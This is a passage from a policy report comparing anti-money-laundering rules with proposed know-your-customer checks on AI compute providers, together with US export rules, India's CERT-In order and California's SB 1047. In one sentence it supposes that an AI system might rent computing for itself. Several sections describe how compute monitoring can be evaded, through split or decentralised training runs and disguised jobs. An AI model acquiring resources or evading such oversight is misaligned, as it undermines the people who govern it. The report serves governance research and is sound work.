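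A table the FATF has published since 2024 may indicate which jurisdictions it will look at. The table shows what FATF members have done about crypto, and what non-members have done if they account for more than 0.25% of global crypto trading or are among the 30 jurisdictions where crypto use is most widespread. Together, these jurisdictions cover about 97% of the world market. They include Vietnam, which reported in 2026 that it had not decided how to treat crypto firms, and Argentina, an FATF member with no Travel Rule law.

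The FATF normally reviews each country every several years, with crypto as one subject among many. For this review, it chose a single technology, selected countries by their share of the market, and set publication dates less than a year away. The FATF needed to do this seven years after adopting the standard, which suggests that ordinary peer review was too slow for this sector. It will not be clear whether the new review works better until the second set of results, at the earliest.

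### Wallets with no firm to do the check

Better supervision would not close every gap, because people can hold crypto without a firm. They can keep the secret key to their funds in their own wallet, either an app or a small device, and pay one another directly. The FATF calls these wallets "unhosted". A payment between two of them involves no firm with a duty to identify anyone or report suspicions, just as nobody checks who uses an open-weight AI model on privately owned hardware.

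Of 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of direct crypto payments between users, 58 called it high, but only 31 of 133 collect and assess data on the volume of these payments. The FATF has tried to measure the volume but could not give a definitive figure, because estimates from companies that analyse blockchains differed too widely.

Suppose Mei moves her bitcoin from the Singapore exchange to her own wallet, then pays Paul from there into a wallet he holds himself. The exchange knows that Mei withdrew the money, and anyone can see the later payment on the blockchain, but nobody has a record that the second wallet is Paul's. If he sells the bitcoin through a licensed exchange, that exchange will identify him. Investigators can then connect Mei's withdrawal to Paul's sale, unless other wallets and payments in between make the bitcoin too hard to trace. If he spends it directly with someone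 who accepts crypto, investigators may never learn who he is.

The rules therefore work best where crypto meets ordinary money. This still helps, since most people eventually want to pay rent or buy food, but it helps less as more sellers accept crypto. According to the FATF, terrorist groups including Islamic State and al-Qaida already work around the checks. They change wallet addresses often, split funds into very small amounts and favour stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar.

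Stablecoins do give authorities another company to approach. Some issuers can freeze tokens in any wallet, including a self-held one. One issuer froze more than $29 million linked to the Cambodian conglomerate. The conglomerate then launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, removes the firm from trading and lending too, by having software on a blockchain carry out the transactions. The FATF's standards apply only if a person or company controls the software in practice, and governments have rarely been able to show that anyone does. In 2026, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi service on their territory that fell under the rules, and only two had licensed or registered one.

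## What would a compute provider have to check?

A compute provider would have to check who its customer is, who owns the customer and how much computing the customer uses. Providers already hold much of this information for billing. They would find it much harder to learn what the computing is for, because they normally cannot look at a customer's code or data. Two papers from 2023 and 2024 set out most of the ideas. Since then, researchers have become better at recognising AI training without seeing the code or data, but new methods have made it easier for a customer to split a training run among several providers.

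### The 2023 proposal

Microsoft and some AI researchers had already suggested know-your-customer checks on large users of AI computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) turned the idea into a detailed plan for the United States. At the time, US export controls did not yet cover rented chips, and some members of Congress wanted to ban rentals to Chinese companies.

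Egan and Heim preferred checks to a ban because rented computing is easier to control than exported hardware. The US government cannot take back a chip once it has left the country, but a provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to know which companies, including American ones, were training the most powerful models.

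The table lists what a provider would do under their plan.

| Step | What the provider would do |
|---|---|
| Identify the company | Collect its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, address, tax number, and lists of directors, senior managers and board members |
| Identify the people behind it | Collect the names, birth details, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners |
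| Verify | Compare the answers with company registers and other government records |
| Learn the purpose | Get a broad description of the project, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets the computing |
| Monitor | Watch for use that outgrows the stated project or does not fit it |
| Report | Tell the government about customers who match a "high-risk" profile |
| Keep records | Note each decision to provide or refuse large amounts of computing |

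Egan and Heim thought providers should also use identity checks to confirm that a genuine legal entity is responsible for each account, because an AI system might one day try to rent computing for itself. Banks have not needed checks for this purpose.

The full checks would apply only to customers whose total computing reached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount developers had used for the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of customers would have reached it. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that financial firms worldwide spent $274 billion on compliance in 2022. They expected computing checks to avoid a similar burden because the scheme would cover few providers and customers, nearly all of them large.

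Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. It might have to fall as developers learned to get the same ability from less computing, or rise if society became better protected against what AI could do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that governments may have to monitor more of the world's computing if dangerous AI needs less of it over time.

There is also pressure to raise the threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the computing used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more developers each year. Some researchers want the European Union to raise its threshold tenfold. But if a government keeps raising the threshold, it stops watching models that were among the most powerful a few years earlier, even if they are still dangerous. Lowering it brings in universities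 and small firms and makes the checks more expensive, so Egan and Heim's argument that the scheme would be cheap depends on the threshold staying high.

### Four roles for a provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues treat customer checks as part of a wider job for compute providers. They describe providers as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, and examine how much of each role a provider could perform with its existing tools.

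As a securer, the provider protects its buildings, machines and networks so that thieves cannot steal a customer's model. This matters for customer checks because a thief could run a stolen model elsewhere under another name. Heim and colleagues judged that the usual protections would probably stop opportunists if customers also took precautions, but not skilled hackers working for a state.

As a record keeper, the provider records who used how many chips and when. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible because providers already do it for their own business. In many cases, the government would see the records only when existing law entitled it to, for example with a warrant. After an incident, investigators could use them to identify who had trained or run a model, much as the FBI used a Dubai exchange house's copy of an identity card after September 2001.

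As a verifier, the provider tests what customers tell it. If a customer has used enough computing to train one very large model but says it trained several smaller ones, the provider would check whether the pattern of use supports this. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could confirm customers' identities with rigorous checks. For the largest customers, they suggested using the enhanced due diligence that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer.

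As an enforcer, the provider refuses, slows or cuts off service. It can easily do this to a whole account, but it cannot pick out one dangerous model from a customer's other jobs because that would require looking at the customer's code or data.

A provider can perform these roles best if it gains nothing from hiding what its customers do. But some leading AI developers run their own data centres, and others have close financial ties to the company that supplies their computing. The provider and the developer then both profit from fast progress and have a reason to report falsely. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, whistleblower schemes and possibly licences for providers. Egan and Heim had earlier considered extending the checks to companies that use their own computing. They also concluded that regulators should be willing to impose substantial penalties, because banks ignored a reporting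 duty in the early years of the Bank Secrecy Act, when nobody enforced it.

### What a provider can see

To find out what providers know about their customers, Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them and read the privacy policies of several more. The table summarises the results.

| Information | What it can show | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, billing address, payment card and internet address | Who the customer claims to be | Yes |
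| Billing records: type and number of chips, and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes |
| Measurements of a group of machines, such as power use and traffic between them | Whether the machines are working together on one job | Yes |
| Measurements of single machines, such as how busy their processors and memory are | A closer estimate of the work done | Some do |
| Code, data and settings | What the job actually does | No |

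Billing records are the most reliable of these, since a customer can hardly use chips without the provider knowing how many it supplied. Power use is less informative. Large training runs draw a lot of power for a long time, but Ansari notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can do the same. Nobody has published figures on how often a system relying on power alone would raise false alarms.

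The last row of the table is the most important for judging danger. Without seeing a customer's code or data, a provider usually cannot tell which model the customer is running, what the customer trained it on or whether anyone tested its safety. Providers promise to keep this information private, and some now sell that privacy as a feature. In confidential computing, a sealed area of the chip processes the data so that even the provider cannot read it. Egan and Heim warned that rules that cut deeply into privacy would provoke a fight with industry, citing the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple as an example.

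Confidential computing might eventually help with verification as well. A customer could use the sealed area to prove one fact, such as that it had run a particular safety test, while keeping everything else secret. In 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. In 2026 Ansari still counted proof of how a customer had trained a model among the least mature methods he reviewed.

### Counting up to a threshold

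A provider can estimate a customer's total computing from its billing records, using the formula:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Take a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked. If a customer rents 29,000 H100s, at about 10^15 operations a second each, for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and they run at 40% utilisation, the total is:

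29,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

That customer would just reach the threshold. The start-up that wanted 1,000 H100s would reach only about 3.5 × 10^24 in the same period and would need almost eight years to get to 10^26. Its order is large enough to fall under the November export rule if its parent company is Chinese, but much too small to reach a threshold aimed at the most powerful models.

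The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumed chip speed and utilisation. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the same period and utilisation, the formula gives about 38,000 chips if each performs 1,000 trillion operations a second, so their estimate implies a speed of about 630 trillion. A regulator would have to specify which speed and utilisation to use, or two providers could report different totals for identical jobs.

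A provider that knows only what the customer rented could assume that every chip runs at full speed. On that assumption, the 29,000 chips would reach the threshold on day 40. This method gives an upper limit on the computing done, so it also flags customers who rent many chips and leave them idle. Measuring how busy the chips are gives a more accurate figure, but requires the provider to collect more data about the customer's work.

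Even an accurate total of a customer's compute does not show how much went into any one model. Developers run experiments and repeat parts of their work, so Egan and Heim estimated that the total could be two to four times what the final training run used. A customer that used exactly 10^26 operations might have trained a model with a quarter to a half of that. The rule would have to state whether the threshold applied to the customer's total or to a single run.

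Egan and Heim recommended warning customers before they reached the threshold, for example at 50% and 80%. In the 100-day example, the warnings would come on days 50 and 80, leaving time to finish the identity and ownership checks. If the customer had not passed them by day 100, the provider would cut off access. They thought customers would rarely reach the threshold unexpectedly. Customers who need thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team in advance, and most customers use either far less computing than the threshold or far more.

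### Telling training from other work

If a rule applies to training runs, the provider also has to know what the chips are being used for. The customer with 29,000 chips might be training one huge model, training 20 smaller ones or answering questions from millions of users, and the bill could be the same in each case. Heim and colleagues call the task of telling these uses apart workload classification.

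A provider can check what a customer's chips are being used for because different kinds of work tend to use the machines differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with each other in regular patterns, but send little to the internet. A service that answers users' questions has to send its answers out to them. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask the customer what the chips are for, then have software compare the answer with the measurements. If the software is unsure, staff would follow up.

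The best-known accuracy figure for software that distinguishes AI workloads is 95%. Heim and colleagues took it from a 2022 study that used MIT's records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips to train software to tell workloads apart across ten model designs. They gave two reasons to expect worse results in a commercial data centre. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than real customers' would be, and the studies covered few types and sizes of machine. They also noted that a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

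The figure also came from cooperative users, who had no reason to hide what they were doing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliable classification as an open question, and in April 2026 Ansari rated the method ready for use only with cooperative customers.

Better evidence came two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). The software it describes identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, though it did worse on some jobs that the researchers had deliberately disguised. It used only readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as temperature and power, so the provider would not need to see the customer's code or data. The largest machines tested had eight chips, and a run on 29,000 may look different, although jobs on several chips were easier to recognise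 than jobs on one.

The result also assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings. That is reasonable if the provider owns the machines and the customer only rents them, but much less so if a developer owns the data centre and has to prove something to a regulator. The chips themselves would then need protection against tampering, and no such system is in general use.

If a provider ran 2,000 large jobs a month that were not training, an error rate of 3% would produce about 60 false flags, which its staff could probably resolve by contacting the customers. That is far more manageable than the tens of thousands of false alerts a bank could get from looking for terrorists among all its account holders. But the provider would be checking only for training, which is usually legitimate, so a correct flag would not show that a job was dangerous.

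Rahman and Tajdari's software estimates the probability that a job is training, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be for the job to be flagged. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer a low cut-off, which misses less training, and providers to prefer a high one, which bothers fewer customers. If a rule left the choice to providers, they would probably miss more training.

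### Customers who use several providers

Bank customers sometimes avoid cash reports by breaking a large deposit into several below $10,000. This practice, called structuring, is a crime in the United States. A compute customer can also split work among providers so that each sees only part of it. If each part looks ordinary, no provider can detect the split from its own records. To detect it, providers would have to share records with each other or send them to a government office that could combine them.

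Providers are competitors, and American antitrust law limits what competitors can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the Department of Commerce to work with the antitrust authorities on guidance. They were fairly hopeful, because those authorities had already accepted that companies could share information about cyber threats. Cryptographic methods also let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

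In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought that splitting a very large training run among providers would be impractical. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold was just above the current generation, a developer of the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few providers had enough chips. This argument only works for a high threshold. If governments lowered the threshold because dangerous models needed less computing to train, a developer could find enough providers more easily.

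Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) found in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the risk had increased. Training a model on chips in different places used to work poorly because the chips had to exchange too much data, but newer methods need far less. Kryś and colleagues were unsure how likely anyone was to use these methods to avoid oversight, and they thought work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the problem.

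Using several sites is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, and power shortages give other companies reason to do the same. An office that combined the records would therefore find many legitimate cases and have to ask the developers about them. Those inquiries are easier if the developers have already identified themselves and described their projects.

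Kryś and colleagues also describe projects in which many participants pool their own chips over the internet to train a shared model. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters this way, though these did worse on tests than other models of similar size. If such a project had no central organiser, there might be no customer for anyone to check, as with payments between two self-held crypto wallets. No project had fully done without a central organiser in 2025, but some of the start-ups were aiming to.

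Ansari rates billing records as usable now but customer checks as one step further from use, because providers would have to coordinate. Otherwise, a customer whom one provider refuses can go to another.

### Why a bank has an easier question to answer

A bank sees the sender, receiver and amount of every payment, and the other party's bank usually knows who they are. If a teacher in Lyon sends €900 to a letting agency each month, her bank can see that it is probably rent, and it can also see if she sends €9,000 to a company on a sanctions list.

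A computing job has a customer and a size, but no receiver or stated purpose. A run on 29,000 chips could produce a model that translates documents, one that finds weaknesses in power stations, or one that does both, since developers train general models that people later use in many ways. Any harm might come months later, from someone who has never dealt with the provider. The provider can ask what the computing is for, but Egan and Heim accepted that it would often struggle to verify the answer.

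Providers have some advantages over banks. They would have to examine only a few customers closely, many of them well-known companies. They would also have more time, because a large training run lasts for weeks, while a payment can go through in seconds. During the run, the provider can ask questions and stop the work if the answers are unsatisfactory. These advantages apply to very large customers, but an attacker may need much less computing than those customers use.

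Banks rarely recognise small terrorist plots from payments, and compute providers, which have less information, are unlikely to do better. Their checks are more likely to help the authorities learn who is developing the most powerful models.

### What a suspicious computing report could contain

Egan and Heim's "high-risk" profile is a starting point for a "suspicious computing report", though they did not use that term. A customer might match the profile by appearing on a US sanctions or export-control list, or by having strong links to a country of concern through its owners, directors or internet traffic. Other signs are unclear funding, a base in a country on the FATF's black list, and a request for much more computing than the leading models need.

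Most of these signs concern who the customer is. Banks look for them too, but a suspicious transaction report usually depends on what a customer does. Egan and Heim's monitoring step is closer to that kind of check, because it would pick up a customer whose use grows well beyond the stated project, or one that says it will run a finished model and then appears to be training a new one.

Suppose a company rents 2,000 chips to run a chatbot for online shops. After six weeks, the chips show the steady activity of a training run. The company then orders 10,000 more, and the money comes from a firm that is not named in the contract. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a decision to build its own model with money from a new investor. The provider would ask. If the answer made no sense, it could send a report covering:

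- the customer, its owners and how the provider verified them
- who paid
- the type and number of chips, the dates and the estimated total operations
- the stated purpose, and the measurements that did not fit it
- the customer's explanation
- any linked accounts, and whether the provider had continued, paused or refused service

A provider could write these reports without reading the customer's code or data. To make them comparable, a government would have to define the grounds for suspicion and require every provider to use the same units. It would also have to decide whether a provider could tell a customer about a report. Tipping off a customer is an offence in banking, but a compute provider that asks a customer to explain a mismatch has already revealed that it noticed something.

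Someone with the right knowledge would then have to read the reports. Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the US Department of Commerce that would draw on its export-control office, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit and outside AI researchers. Heim and colleagues also favoured Commerce, partly because one department could then weigh the risks of AI against its benefits to industry. But Commerce is not a police or intelligence agency. A report on an unexplained owner is most useful to someone who can look the owner up in criminal and intelligence files, as a financial intelligence unit is set up to do. Such a unit, however, would need engineers to judge whether 12,000 chips were too many for a chatbot. Either office could work if it had access to the other's skills.

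Whoever read the reports would also learn commercially valuable secrets, such as when a company was training its next model and at what scale. Heim and colleagues warn that governments competing to lead in AI would have a strong incentive to misuse such access. Foreign customers might therefore avoid providers that reported to the US government. For customers in allied countries, the paper suggests that the provider report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the United States. Financial intelligence units already exchange information through the Egmont Group, a network that had 166 members in 2023.

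Egan and Heim expected that if only the United States required checks, some customers and providers would move to countries with looser rules. They wanted the US government to start by persuading other countries to take part, especially in Europe, which had about a quarter of the world's data centres, and in Japan. A body like the FATF would then share information about risks and align countries' standards. The United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries that refused to take part, though Egan and Heim thought goodwill would work better.

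Heim and colleagues were less sure that other governments would want to join. Most countries share an interest in stopping terrorist financing, but some may see loose rules on computing as a way to attract data centres, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes.

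## Which customer checks on computing power are already law?

Since November 2026, American export rules have pushed chip suppliers to find out who rents computing from foreign data centres, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they are barred from buying. India and China require cloud companies to identify all their customers, but they wrote those rules to deal with hacking, fraud and terrorism. No government appears to require the full set of bank-style checks for large users of AI computing. An American plan to identify foreign cloud customers has been only a proposal since 2024, and California's governor vetoed a state version that year.

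### The American plan to identify foreign cloud customers

Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records on them. The order addressed hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers were renting servers from these companies, using them to launch attacks, and moving on before investigators could identify the hackers.

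In October 2023, President Joe Biden also directed Commerce, in Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, to have providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. Commerce put both requirements into a proposed rule on 29 January 2024.

The first part of the proposal would have required each provider to run a customer identification programme, with written procedures for working out which customers were foreign. The provider would have had to collect those customers' names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses, identify their beneficial owners and verify the information. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same, and the American provider would have had to drop any reseller that did not.

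Under the second part, a provider that knew a foreign customer might be training a large model useful for cyberattacks would have had to tell Commerce within 15 days. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Commerce could replace with its own technical criteria.

Under the third part, Commerce could have imposed "special measures", such as forbidding American providers to open accounts for customers from a particular country, or restricting those accounts. Section 311 of the PATRIOT Act gives the Treasury a similar power over foreign countries' access to American banks. Commerce could have put pressure on a country whose cloud resellers served hackers without asking who they were.

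Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. The revocation removed the instruction to require reports on training runs but left in place the 2021 order, which still gives Commerce a basis for the identity checks and special measures. The proposal appears to have been dormant since.

Even a final rule would have required providers of American servers to identify only foreign customers, so it would not have covered an attacker from Ohio.

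### How export law reached rented chips

The export rules began with a different problem, as Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips but could rent time on them in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover rented computing and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

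Data centres spread through the countries around China to meet the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of the chips were probably then smuggled into China, but Chinese companies that could lawfully rent computing power had less reason to buy smuggled chips.

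BIS first responded with advice. Its May 2025 guidance, quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, told chip sellers it was a red flag if a cloud provider could not confirm that its users were not headquartered in China. It also told sellers to look closely at data centres able to supply more than 10 megawatts to servers with advanced chips. The November 2026 rule made similar expectations binding.

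### One order under the November rule

A Swedish data centre might order 2,000 H100s from a server maker and plan to rent half of them to a company in Singapore whose parent is in Shenzhen.

The server maker must first ask the data centre how it checks its customers. The answer must cover whether anyone in Macau or a listed country (one under a US arms embargo) directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. BIS wants the checks to reach owners so that companies cannot escape the rule by restructuring or spinning off businesses. The Swedish firm should therefore discover the parent in Shenzhen.

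The 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, above the 12 million threshold, so the server maker needs a licence before it ships them. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. If the chips were already in Sweden when the Singapore company became a customer, the data centre would need to get the licence itself.

The rule would also apply if a Swedish company rented the chips to train a model for the firm in Shenzhen.

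If the Swedish firm refused to answer, perhaps to protect its customers' privacy, BIS would treat the server maker as knowing of a prohibited use until it resolved the doubt. Export law defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. In a policy statement on AI chips, BIS warns companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding facts that would show they need a licence.

If the data centre has no restricted customers, the server maker can ship without a licence under this part of the rule. The server maker must still warn the data centre that serving such customers above the threshold later would require a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

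As in correspondent banking, American authorities use their power over one firm to influence how a foreign firm treats its customers, though BIS also claims direct authority over the foreign data centre.

The ownership check covers more companies than the licence requirement, which depends only on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A French start-up in which a Chinese fund held a large minority stake could therefore come up in the check without triggering the licence requirement. The rule leaves suppliers to judge when a stake amounts to control.

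### What the threshold covers

The number of chips needed to reach 12 million TPP depends on the chip model. The National Law Review calculated the figures from the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

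The threshold is fixed in TPP, so it will amount to fewer chips as chips get faster unless BIS raises it. It is already less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that each customer could have received without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The next administration never enforced it, and BIS formally withdrew it in the November rule.

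The threshold is also much lower than the one for training reports in Biden's order, because BIS is trying to stop restricted companies from getting useful amounts of computing power for any purpose. Biden's order was meant to identify a few exceptional training runs.

Lawyers disagree about how to add up the chips. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that all companies covered by the rule receive at one data centre or across linked ones. On that reading, ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit. Katten describes the threshold as applying to a single restricted company, which would leave all ten below it. BIS may clarify this after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

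Data centres with a digital connection count as linked, even if they are far apart. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest. A restricted company can still rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected providers.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. This rule would not stop a Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Sweden from renting them in Virginia. American companies get no exemption for their data centres abroad.

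BIS also excluded computing used only for commercial recommender systems, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. Online shops and social networks run these systems constantly to rank or suggest products and content, so the exclusion protects a large ordinary business. It does not cover systems that generate new content. To rely on the exclusion, a supplier has to know both who the customer is and what the customer's chips are doing, but providers normally cannot see how customers use their chips.

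Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant" here, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. It also notes that the rule does not identify the existing prohibition that the licence would exempt them from.

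### Licences for whole countries

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them or why. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. When it reviews an application, it looks at how well the country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

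Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must report each transaction to BIS monthly. According to the National Law Review, the reports list the parties, their ultimate parents, any further users, and the type, number and TPP of the chips. BIS will therefore build a record of who holds advanced chips in the five countries, but not of who rents them.

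The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Neither Congress nor the country concerned has to agree. Commerce also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it could restrict imports from them.

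Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the countries that need a licence, with an exception for preapproved companies. The other firms' summaries list only the five. The summaries probably differ because the November rule also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates.

### Does BIS have the authority?

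BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Renting out a chip does not move it, so BIS brings rentals under the Act by treating a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, even if the chip's location and owner stay the same.

The strongest evidence against this reading is BIS's own record. BIS had advised for years that its rules did not cover computing services, and it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have explicitly given it the power to regulate them. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS could reply that it asked only for certainty, and that the November rule still applies to physical chips, which the 2018 Act plainly covers. The rule seems legally strongest where a supplier is about to ship chips, and weakest where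 a foreign data centre that already owns them takes on a new customer.

BIS also reinterpreted an October 2023 rule that required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now holds that the rule has always covered chips in a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing. It invites companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about past deployments "contestable". A data centre operator that relied on BIS's published advice in 2024 might now have to decide whether to report a violation.

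WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement inside the government. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say this about rules they issue.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreign customers' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It would also cover chips inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that carrying out the act would require more customer checks.

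The House passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026 the House had passed a revised bill, but industry groups and foreign governments objected to such broad power over a service that crosses borders, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored the Senate version (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

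Export law also lets BIS act quickly. The 2018 Act exempts rules made under it from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments before they take effect. BIS could therefore put the November rule into force on the day of publication, while the 2024 identity-check proposal went out for comment and was never finalized.

### Customer checks as a condition of selling chips to China

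In January 2026, BIS loosened one of its export controls and used customer checks to limit the risk. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to customers in China. BIS now considers these sales case by case if the seller meets a list of conditions.

Several conditions protect American buyers. For example, sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before export to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims.

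The Chinese buyer must also have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited users, such as military intelligence bodies, from reaching the chips remotely. The application has to describe those procedures and list remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. A cloud company in Shanghai could have to list most of its customers.

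These conditions are harder to verify than the chips' speed. BIS can confirm a seller's statements by any method it chooses, but it would normally need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in Shanghai. The Institute for Security and Technology considers the H200 conditions difficult to audit and enforce. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the conditions are too weak or so strict that sales are practically impossible.

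The buyer also has little reason to be strict. To satisfy a foreign government, a Chinese cloud company would have to turn away customers its own government may favour. By contrast, a bank that checks its customers answers to a supervisor in its own country.

### India's rule for every customer

In April 2022 CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, ordered data centres, cloud companies, providers of virtual private servers and VPN services to keep details of their customers for at least five years after the customer leaves. (A VPN hides a user's location by sending internet traffic through another computer.) The details include:

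- validated names, addresses and contact numbers
- the dates of the service and the internet addresses assigned to the customer
- the purpose for which the customer hired the service
- the ownership pattern of the customer

The list covers much of customer due diligence, including ownership and purpose, which are among the hardest parts. It applies to customers of any nationality and has no minimum size, so it includes a student who rents one small server as well as a company that rents 1,000 chips. The order requires providers to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them, but not to report suspicious customers or measure how much computing a customer uses.

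VPN companies reacted most strongly, because many promise customers that they keep no records. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in mid-2022, and Proton VPN followed in September. Some kept offering Indian internet addresses from servers in other countries. The Indian hosting company SnTHostings challenged the order in the Delhi High Court. The government refused to exempt the VPN companies, but it gave firms until 25 September 2022 to start validating customers' details.

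The withdrawals show that a provider can escape a national rule by moving its equipment while keeping its customers, as some crypto firms do. A VPN company can rent a few servers in another country within days, but moving an AI data centre would be harder because thousands of chips need a building, a large power supply and cooling. Customers could still move, because they can rent chips abroad as easily as at home, at least until the other country requires the same checks.

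### China, California, Malaysia and Europe

Two Chinese laws on customer checks cover compute providers, though neither mentions AI. The counter-terrorism law, in force since January 2016, requires internet companies, banks, hotels and several other businesses to check customers' identities and refuse service to anyone who will not cooperate. It is the clearest case of a government using one counter-terrorism rule to impose identity checks on both banks and internet firms. An anti-fraud law that took effect in December 2022 applies the same identity-check principle specifically to cloud services and server hosting.

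California came close to a rule written for AI. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, in August 2024. The bill covered operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. If a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and its business purpose
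- assess whether it intended to train such a model
- keep the internet addresses used to reach the cluster, and other records, for seven years
- be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly

The bill's customer checks would have applied regardless of the customer's nationality. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applied to the whole bill, but it is particularly relevant to the customer checks, which would have missed an attacker running a downloaded model on eight chips. A narrower law, SB 53, passed the following year without those checks.

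Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would not identify customers, but an official could compare a data centre's chips and electricity use with the computing it claims to have rented out, much as the US Treasury checked the cash reports of Massachusetts banks.

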